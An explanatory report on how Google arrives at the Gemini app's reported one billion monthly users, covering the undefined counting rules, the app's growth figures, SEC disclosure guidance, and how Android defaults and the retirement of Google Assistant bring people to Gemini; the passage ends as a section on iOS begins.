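# How Google counts the Gemini app's monthly users and reaches them through Android and its other services

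## What is the Gemini app, and what did Google announce?

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for the general public. People type or speak to it, or show it a photo, and it replies with text, speech, images or video. It runs on Android phones, iPhones, Mac computers and the web, and Google offers free and paid plans. On 11 August 2026, Google announced that more than one billion people use the app every month.

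Google also uses the name Gemini for the AI models behind the app and for features in other products, such as the Chrome browser and the Workspace office software. It publishes separate usage figures for several of these, and some of those figures also exceed a billion.

### Models, app and features

The Gemini models are the AI systems themselves, which Google trains and releases in numbered generations and several sizes. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, is a fast and fairly cheap model from May 2026. Outside developers reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Google measures that traffic in tokens, the small units of data that a model processes. Sundar Pichai (2026), chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the traffic was about 22 billion tokens a minute and that more than 9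 million developers a month were building with the models.

Many people therefore use a Gemini model without opening a Google product. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) named Salesforce and Shopify among the software companies that use Gemini. He also said Google was working with Apple on the next generation of Apple's models, which would build on Gemini technology.

The Gemini app is one product that runs on these models, and Google can change the model while the app stays the same, as it did in October 2026. Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that from 9 October, people with free accounts lost access to Flash and Pro and could use only Flash-Lite, a light model. Four days later Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. The only consumers who got it were paying subscribers, who could use it in both the Gemini app and AI Mode, the conversational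 form of Google Search.

AI Mode, a feature of Search, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, run on Gemini models but are not part of the Gemini app. In *I/O 2026*, his speech at Google's yearly developer conference, Pichai (2026) described others: Ask Maps, which takes long questions about places; Ask YouTube, which jumps to the relevant moment in a video; and Docs Live, which turns spoken notes into a document. He said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. In July he said more than 140 million people had used Ask YouTube in June. Gemini Enterprise, a platform on which companies build and run AI agents for their staff, had more than 8 million paid seats by February 2026.

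When Pichai said the Gemini app had just over 900 million users, he also gave figures of 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and 1 billion for AI Mode. Both Search features had more users than the app, so the app's figure cannot include all the users of either one. Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication, also treats the August figure as a count for the app alone.

The same arithmetic does not help with smaller features such as Gemini in Chrome. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, listed the Gemini app, AI Mode and Gemini in Chrome as three places where people could use a new personalisation feature. That suggests Google considers them separate products, but the company has not published its rule for counting someone as a user of the app.

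### Monthly, weekly and daily active users

A product's monthly active users are the users a company counts as having used it at least once in a month. Weekly and daily active users are counted the same way over a week or a day. Each company decides what counts as use.

Suppose an app has three users. Anna opens it every day, Ben opens it every Sunday, and Carla opens it once, on Tuesday the 9th. The app has three monthly active users. It has three weekly active users in the week of the 9th and two in any other full week, and on most days its only daily active user is Anna. The monthly figure would still be three if Ben came every day or Anna came only once, so it measures how many people a product reaches but is a poor measure of how much they use it.

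Google reports usage of its products over different periods. It gives a monthly figure for the Gemini app. For Antigravity, its tool for programming with AI agents, it has given a weekly figure, more than 2.4 million in July 2026. Pichai (2025) gave a daily figure for AI Mode, over 75 million in October 2025.

The Gemini app's monthly users roughly quadrupled in five months, from 90 million in October 2024, as Schoon reported in *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* (2025), to 350 million in March 2025. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* (2025) described the March figure as "up from 9 million daily users in October 2024". Comparing a monthly count with an earlier daily count makes the increase look 39-fold.

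### The announcement of 11 August 2026

Google announced in a short blog post, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), that the app had "officially surpassed 1 billion monthly users" and called it the fastest-growing product in Google's history. Pichai posted the news on X the same day, calling the app "our 14th to hit the 1B-user mark". iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026) reproduces most of his post.

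The other thirteen products had all passed a billion users by May. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists them: Gmail, Search, Android, Chrome, Drive, Maps, Play, Calendar, Photos, Authenticator, Lens, Messages and YouTube. AI Overviews and AI Mode are not on the list, although each had more than a billion monthly users by then. If the list is right, Google treats those two as parts of Search and the Gemini app as a separate product.

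The claim about speed is harder to check because Google did not say in its post whether "fastest-growing" means the shortest time from launch to a billion users or the most users gained in a year, and it did not include growth figures for its older products. The Gemini app also had help that Gmail or Maps lacked in their early years. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) points out that Google has built Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace, most of which already had billions of users.

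Search Engine Journal noticed that Google wrote "monthly users" in August, after reporting "monthly active users" in its earlier results. The change probably means nothing, since Alphabet went back to "monthly active users" in the presentation for its October results. Google did not say in August how many of the billion users pay for the app. In October, according to Rijo, Alphabet again gave no number of paying AI subscribers and no revenue for the app.

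### How the figure grew

The oldest monthly figures come from an antitrust hearing in April 2025, where Google showed a slide that put Gemini at 350 million monthly users in March. The US Justice Department was arguing that the court should stop Google from extending its dominance in search into AI, so Google had a reason to look small. It had the opposite incentive at its own conference a month later, when Google (2025) reported over 400 million monthly active users. The two figures are still consistent, and Google may well have used the same count for both.

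The largest jump between two of Google's own announcements came later that year, from more than 450 million monthly users in July (Google, 2025) to over 650 million in October, as Pichai reported. In September, Google credited its image model, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users (9to5Google, 2025), roughly a ninth of the increase.

| Date | Occasion | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Source |
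|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Court exhibit, shown in April 2025 | 90 million | Schoon |
| March 2025 | Same court exhibit | 350 million | Schoon |
| May 2025 | I/O 2025 | over 400 million | Google |
| July 2025 | Results for the second quarter of 2025 | more than 450 million | Google |
| October 2025 | Results for the third quarter of 2025 | over 650 million | Pichai |
| February 2026 | Results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | over 750 million | Pichai |
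| April 2026 | Results for the first quarter of 2026 | no figure in Pichai's remarks | Pichai |
| 19 May 2026 | I/O 2026 | over 900 million | Pichai |
| 22 July 2026 | Results for the second quarter of 2026 | 950 million | Pichai |
| 11 August 2026 | Blog post and Pichai's message on X | over 1 billion | Google |
| 28 October 2026 | Results for the third quarter of 2026 | over 1 billion | Rijo |

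Press reports do not always match these entries. SiliconANGLE placed the 2026 conference in June, but Google dated the transcript of the speech 19 May, and Pichai had ended his April remarks by inviting listeners to I/O on that day. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gave the October figure as "1 billion users" without saying they were monthly users, which makes it sound like a count of everyone who has ever tried the app.

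Most of the figures are thresholds, so "over 650 million" could mean 651 million users or 699 million. Rijo subtracted one threshold from another and got a gain of about 350 million users, or 54%, in the year to October 2026, and about 50 million, or 5%, since July. Those results are exact only if the user count equaled the threshold each time. Every figure Google has announced since May 2025 is a multiple of 50 million, so the company may be rounding down to the nearest 50 million. If so, the app had between 650 and 700 million users in October 2025 and gained more than 300 million over the following year, but nobody outside Google can work out the exact gain.

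The October statement doesn't show whether the app grew after August, because Alphabet only repeated the threshold that Google had already announced. The app gained about 50 million users in the 64 days between I/O and the July results, and then apparently another 50 million in the next 20 days. By 28 October it would have had roughly 1.06 billion users at the slower rate, or 1.2 billion at the faster one. "Over one billion" fits either estimate, or even a small decline from a peak in September. The app may have passed 1.1 billion without Google announcing it, since the company doesn't give a new figure on every occasion. Pichai gave none in April 2026, only weeks before he announced 900 million.

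The sudden acceleration in July and August may be an effect of how Google reported its numbers. Pichai's figure of 950 million could have been for June, the last month of the quarter he was reporting on, and rounding could have hidden part of the earlier gain.

### The usage facts that Google published with the milestone

Google's August post also contained some facts about how people use the app. Search Engine Journal warned readers against adding the percentages together, because each has a different base:

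- **63% of users talk to Gemini.** This is a share of people. Google did not say over what period it counted them.
- **Busy parents are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks.** This compares parents with some other group, which Google did not name, and it gave the actual rate for neither.
- **One in five Gemini Live interactions goes beyond voice.** Gemini Live is the app's mode for spoken conversation in real time, and in these cases people also share their screen or a live camera picture. The base is interactions in Gemini Live, not all use of the app.
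- **38% of school requests include an attachment.** The base is requests about schoolwork.
- **Gemini generates more than 150 million images a day.** This is a total, with no percentage involved.

The post also put the number of active users on Apple's iOS at more than 100 million.

The 63% voice figure is the easiest to misread. As Google worded it, the figure includes a person who speaks to the app once and types a hundred requests, so most requests may still be typed. Google said that more users now rely on voice alone, but it published no earlier percentage to compare with the 63%. The figure alone therefore can't show the "clear pivot away from traditional typed text prompts" that iPhone in Canada saw in the data.

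iPhone in Canada also credited the 150 million daily images to small business owners and creators. Google gave that number for Gemini as a whole and mentioned small businesses as one group that likes the feature. Spread evenly over a billion monthly users, 150 million images a day comes to about one image per person per week.

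## What makes someone a monthly user?

Google has not explained how it defines a monthly active user of the Gemini app, as SiliconANGLE pointed out on the day of the announcement. Google's post announcing the milestone has a headline about people "using the Gemini app every month", but no definition of "using". Pichai also gave no definition in his February remarks on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Google's help pages list the products it groups under the Gemini name, but those pages deal with people's data, and the list is not a rule for counting users.

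### How the press read the figure

Without a definition from Google, news organisations described the figure differently. According to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*, it covers people who open the app or the website "and nothing else", which leaves out Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Android. AFP's *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* (2026) reports that Google calculated the figure from the number of people who use the app "across its ecosystem". SiliconANGLE wrote only that Google had not explained its definition.

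Neither of the first two interpretations is backed by a Google source that readers can check. The Next Web cited no source for its rule. AFP attributed the calculation to Google but didn't quote a definition or a spokesperson.

AFP's phrase could plausibly mean that Google counts the app on every kind of device. It could also mean that Google counts everyone who encounters Gemini in any product in its ecosystem, which the same story later describes as running "from search and Gmail to Google Maps and YouTube". The separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode rule out this wider meaning. IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reported that Pichai again gave AI Mode its own, larger figure in July.

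The narrower reading appeared well before August. Li (2025), in *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers*, inferred that the October 2025 figure "should just be for the standalone Gemini app". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*, was less sure and asked whether using Gemini through Docs or Gmail would make someone a "Gemini user". After a reader sent him Alphabet's exact wording, "the Gemini App", he added that this presumably meant the Android and iPhone apps and direct visits to the website.

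Both writers reasoned from the product's name and how Google used it. This works fairly well for Gmail and Docs, but less well for Android phones, Chrome and cars, because Google sometimes uses the name "Gemini app" for all three.

### What Google includes in "Gemini Apps"

The fullest list is in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers that accompany it. As of 26 October 2026, Google wrote that "Gemini Apps" include only the following:

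- the website, gemini.google.com, and Gemini in browser sidebars
- the mobile apps, on Android phones and the devices paired with them, and on iOS
- the macOS app
- Gemini in Google Messages, in some places
- Gemini in Android Auto, in Google built-in (software that carmakers install in the car itself) and in navigation
- Gemini on Google TV, on devices with the new version
- Gemini in Chrome
- Gemini on Android XR, Google's system for headsets and glasses

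Just below the list, Google adds that it sometimes uses "Gemini app" to mean the whole set. If the name has that meaning in the August figure, the figure includes people who used Gemini only in Chrome or only in a car, and The Next Web's reading is too narrow.

But Google also uses the name more narrowly. In April, Pichai spoke of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome as two different places to use a new feature. The privacy list is also long because it has to cover every product in which Google handles data under the same terms, and the staff who prepare a user count don't have to follow it. The list is therefore good evidence of what Google treats as one product for privacy purposes, but weaker evidence of whom it counts as a user.

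For Android, the list includes the app "as your default digital assistant". Google also notes there that its general Google app hosts Gemini, even for people who have downloaded the separate Gemini app. An older help page, Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app*, defines the app similarly. It explains that a voice command or a long press of the power button opens an overlay rather than the full app. A person could therefore use what Google calls the Gemini app for months without opening the full app.

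The Next Web's rule would exclude these people if "open" means opening the full app. But SiliconANGLE assumed that Google includes them when it wrote that a meaningful share of the monthly users had arrived through a default rather than by choosing to download anything.

Some facts in Google's August post fit SiliconANGLE's assumption. Google mentioned a growing number of "voice only" users and said that Gemini can carry out actions in more than 40 Android apps, both of which are typical of a phone assistant. These facts don't confirm the assumption, though, because a voice-only user may be someone who opens the full app and taps the microphone.

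The list has also changed. In April 2024, Google (2024) named the website and the mobile apps, and wrote "include" where it now writes "include only". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Google added Google built-in on 29 April 2026, more than three months before the milestone. Messages, Android Auto and Chrome were already on the list by then.

If Google's count follows the list, each addition to it can bring in people who use Gemini nowhere else, and some of the growth since February would come from a broader product. Google has not said whether it kept the scope the same between announcements.

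### Decisions behind a user count

Besides choosing which products to include, Google has to decide which actions make someone a user, what period to count over, and how to recognise someone it has already counted.

Google could count everyone who opens the app, or only those who send a prompt or give a voice command. Someone who follows a link to gemini.google.com, looks at the page and leaves would be a user under the first rule but not the second. The Next Web repeated a remark from the technology site Ars Technica that the total includes anyone who used Gemini "only once in the past month". That follows from the ordinary meaning of a monthly count, but it doesn't define "used".

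A monthly user count can cover a calendar month or the most recent 28 or 30 days. A 31-day month gives occasional users about 11% more days to be counted than a 28-day period does. A company can also choose to publish the count for its latest month, its best month or the average for a quarter.

Google's headline refers to people, but a company can directly observe only accounts and devices. Suppose Anna uses Gemini with a personal account on her phone and tablet, with a work account on a laptop, and without signing in on a library computer. She is one person who has used two accounts and four devices, so she could add anything from one to four to the total, depending on the counting rule.

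When people sign in, Google can easily count their devices as one user. It states in its privacy notice that it keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini Apps until that person deletes their Google Account. In a tally of accounts, someone's phone and tablet would therefore count once. Their work account would add a second user unless Google linked the two accounts.

When people use Gemini without signing in, Google processes details such as their IP address and browser type but does not associate the data with their account. Google could leave these people out of its count, which would make the total too low. It could also count browsers, in which case Anna's use of Gemini at the library might add another user. This probably affects the website more than the phone apps because, according to the older help page, people must sign in to use the mobile app.

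Google warns that Gemini may activate by accident when it detects a noise like "Hey Google" or when someone touches the wrong part of a phone. If Gemini responds, Google treats the input "like a normal activation". That statement is about data handling, but a user count drawn from the same records would include these accidents unless Google removed them. An accident adds to the monthly total only if the person does not otherwise use Gemini that month, and Google has not said how many such people there are.

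### Which uses count?

The table below applies this evidence to some common cases. It says "counted" or "not counted" only where Google's own statements leave little doubt. For the other cases, it gives the likelier answer if there is one.

| Use | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt in the mobile app | Counted | This is the plainest use of the product named in the announcement |
| A visit to the website without a prompt | Undisclosed | The website is on Google's list, but Google has not said whether a visit is enough |
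| A timer set by voice through the Android overlay | Undisclosed, probably counted | Google's list includes the app as the phone's default assistant |
| Gemini in Chrome | Undisclosed | It is on Google's list, but Pichai has named it separately from the app |
| The Gemini side panel in Gmail | Undisclosed, probably not counted | It is not on Google's list |
| AI Mode | Not counted | Pichai gives a separate figure, which was larger than the app's in July |
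| The Gemini app with a work account | Undisclosed, probably counted | Google describes this as use of Gemini Apps, possibly under different data terms |
| A watch paired with an Android phone | Undisclosed | Google's list includes paired devices |
| A car | Undisclosed | Android Auto and Google built-in are on Google's list |
| A home speaker | Undisclosed, probably not counted | Google treats Gemini for Home as a separate service, with its own history and settings |
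| A Siri request answered by a model based on Gemini | Undisclosed, almost certainly not counted | Siri is not on Google's list, and Alphabet describes the models as Apple's |

Whether searching Gmail with Gemini counts as using the Gemini app depends on where a person types the request. Someone who connects Gmail to the app and asks the app to find an email is clearly using it. Typing the same request in Gmail's own side panel probably doesn't count, even though a Gemini model may answer in both places.

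Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is further removed from the Gemini app because Apple would be using Gemini technology in its own product, much as Salesforce and Shopify do.

Some of the undisclosed cases probably make little difference to the total. Most people who speak to Gemini on a watch or in a car likely also use it on their phone in the same month, so they would already be counted. Gemini Enterprise's paid seats in February equaled only about 1% of the app's monthly users. Chrome and the Android overlay could matter much more, because both put Gemini in front of people who may never open the app.

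### Does US securities law require a definition?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, issued guidance on performance metrics in January 2020. The official text, in the Federal Register (2020), names daily and monthly active users among the metrics it covers. When a company uses such a metric, the SEC generally expects it to provide:

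- a clear definition, including how the company calculates the metric
- the reasons why the metric is useful to investors
- an account of how managers use it to run or monitor the business

The SEC also asks companies to consider disclosing any estimates or assumptions behind the number if omitting them would make the number materially misleading. A company that changes its method should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures, to the extent that these are material. If the change is significant enough, the company may need to recalculate its earlier figures. If Google made such disclosures for the Gemini app, readers might be able to answer most of the questions in the table and tell whether additions to the product had increased the count.

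However, the SEC wrote the guidance for "management's discussion and analysis" (MD&A), the section of a company's annual and quarterly reports (Forms 10-K and 10-Q) where managers explain the financial results. Google announced the billion users in a blog post and on X, and Pichai gave several of the earlier figures in speeches and earnings calls.

Lawyers did not fully agree on whether the guidance applies to earnings releases, in which companies announce their results to the press and investors. The law firm Proskauer took it to cover only the MD&A, but advised companies to consider similar disclosure in their earnings releases. Wilson Sonsini's *SEC Issues New Guidance on the Use of KPIs and Metrics* took much the same view. But *Effective Soon*, from the Practising Law Institute, which trains lawyers, said the guidance "may well apply" to year-end earnings releases and "will almost certainly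 apply" to those for the first quarter.

The SEC's wording supports the narrower view, since its summary of the guidance mentions only metrics "in MD&A". Even for those metrics, what the SEC expects depends on each company's facts and circumstances.

Stricter rules apply to some numbers that companies give outside their formal reports. Under Regulation G, a company that publishes an adjusted financial figure, such as profit without certain costs, must show how it relates to the standard accounting figure. The SEC does not apply this rule to operating statistics such as subscriber numbers. On the February earnings call, Alphabet's head of investor relations, Jim Friedland, told listeners where to find the reconciliation for the adjusted financial figures. Pichai then gave the number of Gemini users without any explanation.

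The SEC can still ask about a metric that a company uses outside its filings. In a letter quoted by JD Supra, a legal publisher, SEC staff noted that the media company News Corp had cited performance indicators on its earnings calls. The staff asked News Corp to discuss measures such as broadcast subscribers and unique users in its management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) if it used them to manage the business, or to explain why this was unnecessary. News Corp agreed to revise its future filings. The law firm Locke Lord warned that repeatedly using a metric in earnings releases and analyst calls may suggest that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

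SEC staff could ask Alphabet the same question, and some evidence suggests that its managers do use the number of Gemini users to make decisions. Li mentioned a report that Pichai had set a target of 500 million users for the end of 2025. On the February call, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said sales and marketing expenses had risen 12%, mainly because of marketing for the Gemini app and Search.

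Alphabet could reasonably respond that investors don't need a precise count of the people who use one app, especially one whose revenue it does not report separately. The company's revenue in 2025 was $403 billion, most of it from established businesses such as Search, YouTube and cloud computing.

### How Google counted Google+ users

Google was more specific about where it counted users of Google+, the social network it launched in 2011 to compete with Facebook. According to MarTech's *Google+ Hits 400 Million Upgraded Accounts*, Google said in 2012 that Google+ had 100 million monthly active users on either its website or its mobile app. Google did not specify what someone had to do there to count as active.

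In December 2012, Google published two figures instead. It said 235 million people were active "across Google" and 135 million were active in just the stream, the feed of posts that made up the social network itself. The larger figure included people who recommended an app in Google Play with the "+1" button, used the Hangouts feature in Gmail or connected with friends in Search, even if they never read a post on Google+.

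By October 2013, both numbers had more than doubled. *540 Million Google+ Users, 300 Million Core Users* (2013), a post on the unofficial blog Google Operating System, gave 540 million people active across Google each month and 300 million in the stream. Counting activity across Google made the network look 80% larger than counting the stream alone.

The smaller figure was also broader than it sounded, since some of the "in stream" activity took place outside Google+ itself, according to MarTech. This mattered because people were comparing the figure with those of other social networks, and 300 million put Google+ well ahead of Twitter, which had recently reported 215 million monthly active users. Digital Trends' *Google+ user numbers tell an incomplete story* called the method "fishy" and credited the technology news site AllThingsD with getting Google to confirm how it worked.

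Google presents the Gemini figure as a count for one app and reports AI Mode separately, so it is not an exact parallel to the 540 million for Google+. But Google+ had two published numbers, so readers could see how much the definition mattered. The equivalent for Gemini would be one figure for people who open the app or the website and another that adds the Android overlay, Chrome and cars. Google has published only one total and has not said which of these it is closer to.

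## How does Android bring people to Gemini?

According to Google, holding down the power button can open Gemini on most Android phones. Until recently, the same press opened Google's older voice assistant, Google Assistant, on many of those phones. Google began removing Assistant from Android in September 2026, and Gemini has taken its place. Android owners can therefore become Gemini users without looking for the app or deciding to try it. Google has not said how many of the billion monthly users started this way.

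### From a new phone to a first request

Gemini is the default assistant on Google's Pixel 9 and later phones, according to Google's *Use Gemini, your AI assistant, on your Pixel phone*, so it opens with a voice command, a button press or a gesture. It is also the default on some phones from other makers, although Google doesn't list them.

The buyer signs in to a Google Account, which Gemini requires and most people need anyway to download apps. Holding the power button then opens the overlay, a panel on top of the current screen where the buyer can type or speak a request. On other phones, the gesture may be a long touch on the Home button or a swipe up from a bottom corner. *Android is reimagining your phone with Gemini* (Samat, 2024) lists the corner swipe for Samsung phones and the power button for Pixels.

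The voice command takes more setup. Before "Hey Google" works, the owner has to turn on Voice Match and record a few phrases, which Google uses to build a model of the owner's voice.

In this sequence the buyer chose a phone and signed in to an account, but never chose an assistant. Pressing the button is a choice of sorts, though some people will press it by accident or to switch the phone off, which is what a long press did on many older phones.

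The buyer may also find a Gemini icon among the phone's apps. Google writes that the app comes "pre-downloaded on certain devices". Bayton's *Gemini*, an entry in a database of Android apps compiled from contributors' devices, gives some idea of how common this is. In 57 of 74 observations, Gemini was part of the device's original software and had since been updated. The app had the same Google signature on devices from 11 makes.

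The sample can't show what share of all Android phones come with the app, because more than half of the models listed are Samsung's and the others include warehouse scanners and laptops. The apps a maker installs also depend on its agreements with Google.

### What people can do in the overlay

The overlay began as a quick way to ask a question. In August 2024 Google let people open it on top of another app and ask about what was on the screen, such as a YouTube video they were watching. They could also generate an image in the overlay and drag it into an email.

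By mid-2026 the overlay included much of what the full app offers. Android Authority's *Google is putting more of Gemini's best features right at your fingertips* reported that Google had added video generation, music creation, Canvas (a workspace for documents and code) and Guided Learning (a study mode) to the overlay's menu. The reviewer thought many people would now have little reason to open the full app except for longer conversations.

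As a result, the number of people who open the full app has become a poorer guide to how many use Gemini on Android.

### Changing or disabling the default

Each way of opening Gemini has its own off switch. The table follows Google's instructions, which warn that the exact steps differ between phones.

| Way of opening Gemini | What the owner has to do first | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "Hey Google" | Turn on Voice Match and record a voice sample | Turn off "Hey Google" in the Gemini app's settings |
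| Holding the power or Home button | Nothing, if Google is the default assistant | Pick another action in the phone's gesture settings |
| Swiping up from a corner | Nothing, if Google is the default assistant | Choose another default assistant, or none |
| Tapping the app's icon | Install the app, if the phone came without it | Delete the app |

The broadest setting is under "Default apps", where Android lists one "Digital assistant app". The phone's owner can replace it with another company's assistant or select "None". Gemini is listed as "Google", and Google says Google Assistant was listed the same way, so the name doesn't show which of the two the phone will open.

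Google warns that deleting the Gemini app "doesn't automatically remove Gemini as your device's default digital assistant". A person who deletes the app can still open Gemini's overlay with the power button.

According to the Bayton database, however, removing the app where Gemini is the default makes a fallback take over, typically Google Assistant if the phone still has it. Google's account is more reliable because it describes Google's own software, and Bayton advises company administrators to test a phone before changing a whole fleet. A fallback to Assistant has also become less likely since Google began removing it.

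### Which app does the work?

Deleting the Gemini app changes so little because the app contains very little. In Bayton's database, its installation file is between 1.9 and 5.4 megabytes, and the app requests at most three Android permissions, which let it check the phone's network connections, measure how much storage it takes up, and keep the phone from sleeping.

None of these gives access to the microphone, the camera or the phone's location, all of which Gemini uses, so other software must handle those parts of a request. Google's documentation points to the Google app, the general search app on most Android phones, which hosts the assistant functions. For example, Gemini gets a phone's location through the permission the owner has given the Google app.

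Android Authority, a technology site that takes apart new versions of the Google app, found a new animation for the Gemini overlay in version 16.26. PhoneArena's *Google is testing a genius new way to use Gemini on Android* (2026) reported that the site later found a button in version 17.30 that would shrink the overlay while Gemini keeps working.

The code for the full app's screens also seems to be in the Google app. Android Authority's *Google is quietly testing a Discover tab in Gemini* found a redesigned sidebar and a new tab for the Gemini app in the Google app's files. These features may never be released, but their code shows where Google's developers are building the product. On this evidence, the Gemini package is little more than an icon that opens part of the Google app.

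This explanation fits what happened when Google launched Gemini on Android in February 2024. Some people ended up with two Gemini icons. 9to5Google (2024) found that both worked exactly the same way, although Android's settings listed one as Google Assistant.

Google also treats the two packages differently on phones that employers manage. Administrators can block the Gemini package, as Google's *Gemini for work on Android* explains. But Google's *Manage system apps on company-owned mobile devices* lists the Google app among the critical system apps that administrators cannot block. They can still use Google's administration console to decide which employees have access to Gemini.

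As of May 2026, Google Assistant was doing part of the work as well. Google described the steps behind a spoken request:

1. Assistant waits in standby until it detects "Hey Google".
2. It compares the voice with the owner's voice model.
3. It passes the request to Gemini.
4. If the request is a quick action that Gemini can't yet handle directly, Assistant helps to carry it out.

Google stored the whole exchange in the person's Gemini activity, including requests that Assistant had helped complete. So someone who asked to turn on the lights could appear in Gemini's records even though Assistant did some of the work. That description predates Assistant's removal, and Google may have changed the arrangement since.

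### The end of Google Assistant

Replacing Google Assistant with Gemini was optional at first. People with Assistant on their phones could accept a notification offering Gemini or download the Gemini app. Either step made Gemini the phone's assistant, so someone who downloaded the app just to try a chatbot also changed what the power button did. They could switch back in the app's menu.

In March 2025, Google announced that it would stop offering the choice between Assistant and Gemini. In *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*, Marquardt (2025) wrote that Google would move more users from Assistant to Gemini over the coming months, and that Assistant would no longer be accessible on most mobile devices later that year. Phones not powerful enough to run Gemini would keep Assistant for the time being.

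Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* that an Android phone or tablet "will be upgraded" to Gemini if it had at least 2 GB of memory and Android 10 or later, and its owner was in one of the 200 or more countries where Gemini was available. This applied whether or not the owner had asked for Gemini. Devices with Android Go, a version of Android for cheap phones, did not qualify.

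PhoneArena (2025) quoted a support notice in which Google said it had hoped to finish replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on most devices by the end of 2025, but now wanted more time to make the change seamless.

Google emailed users the final date for Assistant's shutdown on 4 August 2026. *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September* (Li, 2026) reported that Google would begin removing access on 4 September and expected to take a few weeks. The shutdown also covered headphones, Wear OS watches, and Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Smart speakers, smart displays, and cars with Google built-in kept Assistant.

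By the end of September, the removal had reached many phones. On 28 September, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) described it as widely rolling out. The next day, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) reported that the option to switch back had disappeared from three of Simons's phones, made by Samsung, POCO and vivo. He had just updated the Google app on them to a test version. *Pixel Owners Vent Over Forced Switch From Google Assistant to Gemini* (Kellen, 2026) reported that Google had made a "big final push" that week to move the remaining devices.

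A few people may have avoided the change. In mid-October, *Not ready to give up Google Assistant?* (Bhatia, 2026) reported a workaround that apparently brought Assistant back. Complaints continued into November, when *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones* (Wood, 2026) covered another round on Reddit.

Google announced the billion-user milestone on 11 August, more than three weeks before it began the final removal, so the people it moved in September cannot explain the milestone, though those who switched earlier can. Those people had accepted an offer, bought a new phone or received the upgrade that Google began extending in 2025. Any gain from September would first appear in the October figure, but Alphabet again gave only "over 1 billion".

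### How an Assistant user becomes a Gemini user

Suppose Dan sets a kitchen timer by voice every evening. His phone meets Google's requirements, and one day Google replaces Assistant on it with Gemini. That evening he says "Hey Google" as usual, and Gemini sets the timer.

Dan has not had to do anything new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduces an email in which Google told users that the same voice command or button press would bring up Gemini instead of Assistant. His voice setup carries over. In most countries, Google also checks his recent call and message history from Assistant so that Gemini can identify who he wants to reach. His default assistant in Android's settings is still "Google".

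Dan's request now goes to Gemini. Google probably counts requests made through the overlay, though it hasn't disclosed this. If it does, Dan is a monthly active user even if he has never opened the Gemini app or wanted a chatbot. Kellen's own habits are similar, as he uses Gemini infrequently and mostly for reminders, alarms and the occasional recipe.

Some Assistant users won't move to Gemini. They will turn the feature off, choose a rival assistant or stop using one altogether. Complaints about Gemini suggest why. Simons noted that Assistant could carry out some commands offline, which Gemini can't. Pixel owners quoted by Kellen said Gemini couldn't run home routines that Assistant had handled in seconds, and Kellen still can't get it to navigate to his mother's house by voice.

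These complaints don't show how many people have left. People who post about a forced change mostly dislike it, although Kellen also found some who were content. Many of the critics evidently still use Gemini, so they may be in the monthly count.

Google has published very little about how many people have moved from Assistant to Gemini. In March 2025, when the Gemini app had 350 million monthly users, Marquardt wrote that "millions of people" had already switched. That could mean 1% of the app's users at the time or most of them. Google hasn't updated that figure or said how many people it moved without their asking.

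### Sensor Tower's estimate for the United States

In late 2025, the app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that about twice as many US Android users reached Gemini through features of the operating system as through the standalone app, Tech Digest reported. This estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of how many people Android brings to Gemini.

The two groups can overlap, because the same person can hold the power button and open the app at different times. Suppose 10 million people used the app and 20 million used the system features. If nobody did both, there were 30 million users, and two-thirds of them never opened the app. If all 10 million app users also used the system features, there were 20 million users, and half of them never opened the app.

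If the two-to-one ratio is right, between half and two-thirds of US Android users of Gemini did not use the standalone app at all during the period measured. SiliconANGLE offered no measurement for its inference that a meaningful share of Gemini's users arrived through a default, but this estimate supports it. Google's total for these users also depends on its definition of a user, since counting only people who open the full app would give a third to a half of the number it would get by including overlay users.

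The ratio is an outside estimate, and its precision is hard to judge. Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide (Muppidi, *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*). That sample would be large enough for a rough ratio if its members used their phones like everyone else. But people who let a firm monitor their phones may differ from those who don't, and only some of the 5 million are Android users in the United States.

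Gemini's overlay is part of the Google app, so a firm that can see only which app is running might confuse a Gemini request with an ordinary search. Sensor Tower may have a way to separate them, but Tech Digest didn't describe one. It also didn't specify which features count as "system-level", or whether an accidental press would make someone a user.

The finding is also a year old. Since then Google has moved more tools into the overlay and removed Assistant, and both changes probably increased the share of people who reach Gemini through Android itself. No comparable figure exists for other countries, where phone makers may sell a different mix of models and people may talk to their phones more or less than Americans do.

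### The 100 million users on iOS

Google has no such advantage on iPhones, where the built-in assistant is Apple's Siri and people who want the Gemini app have to download it.

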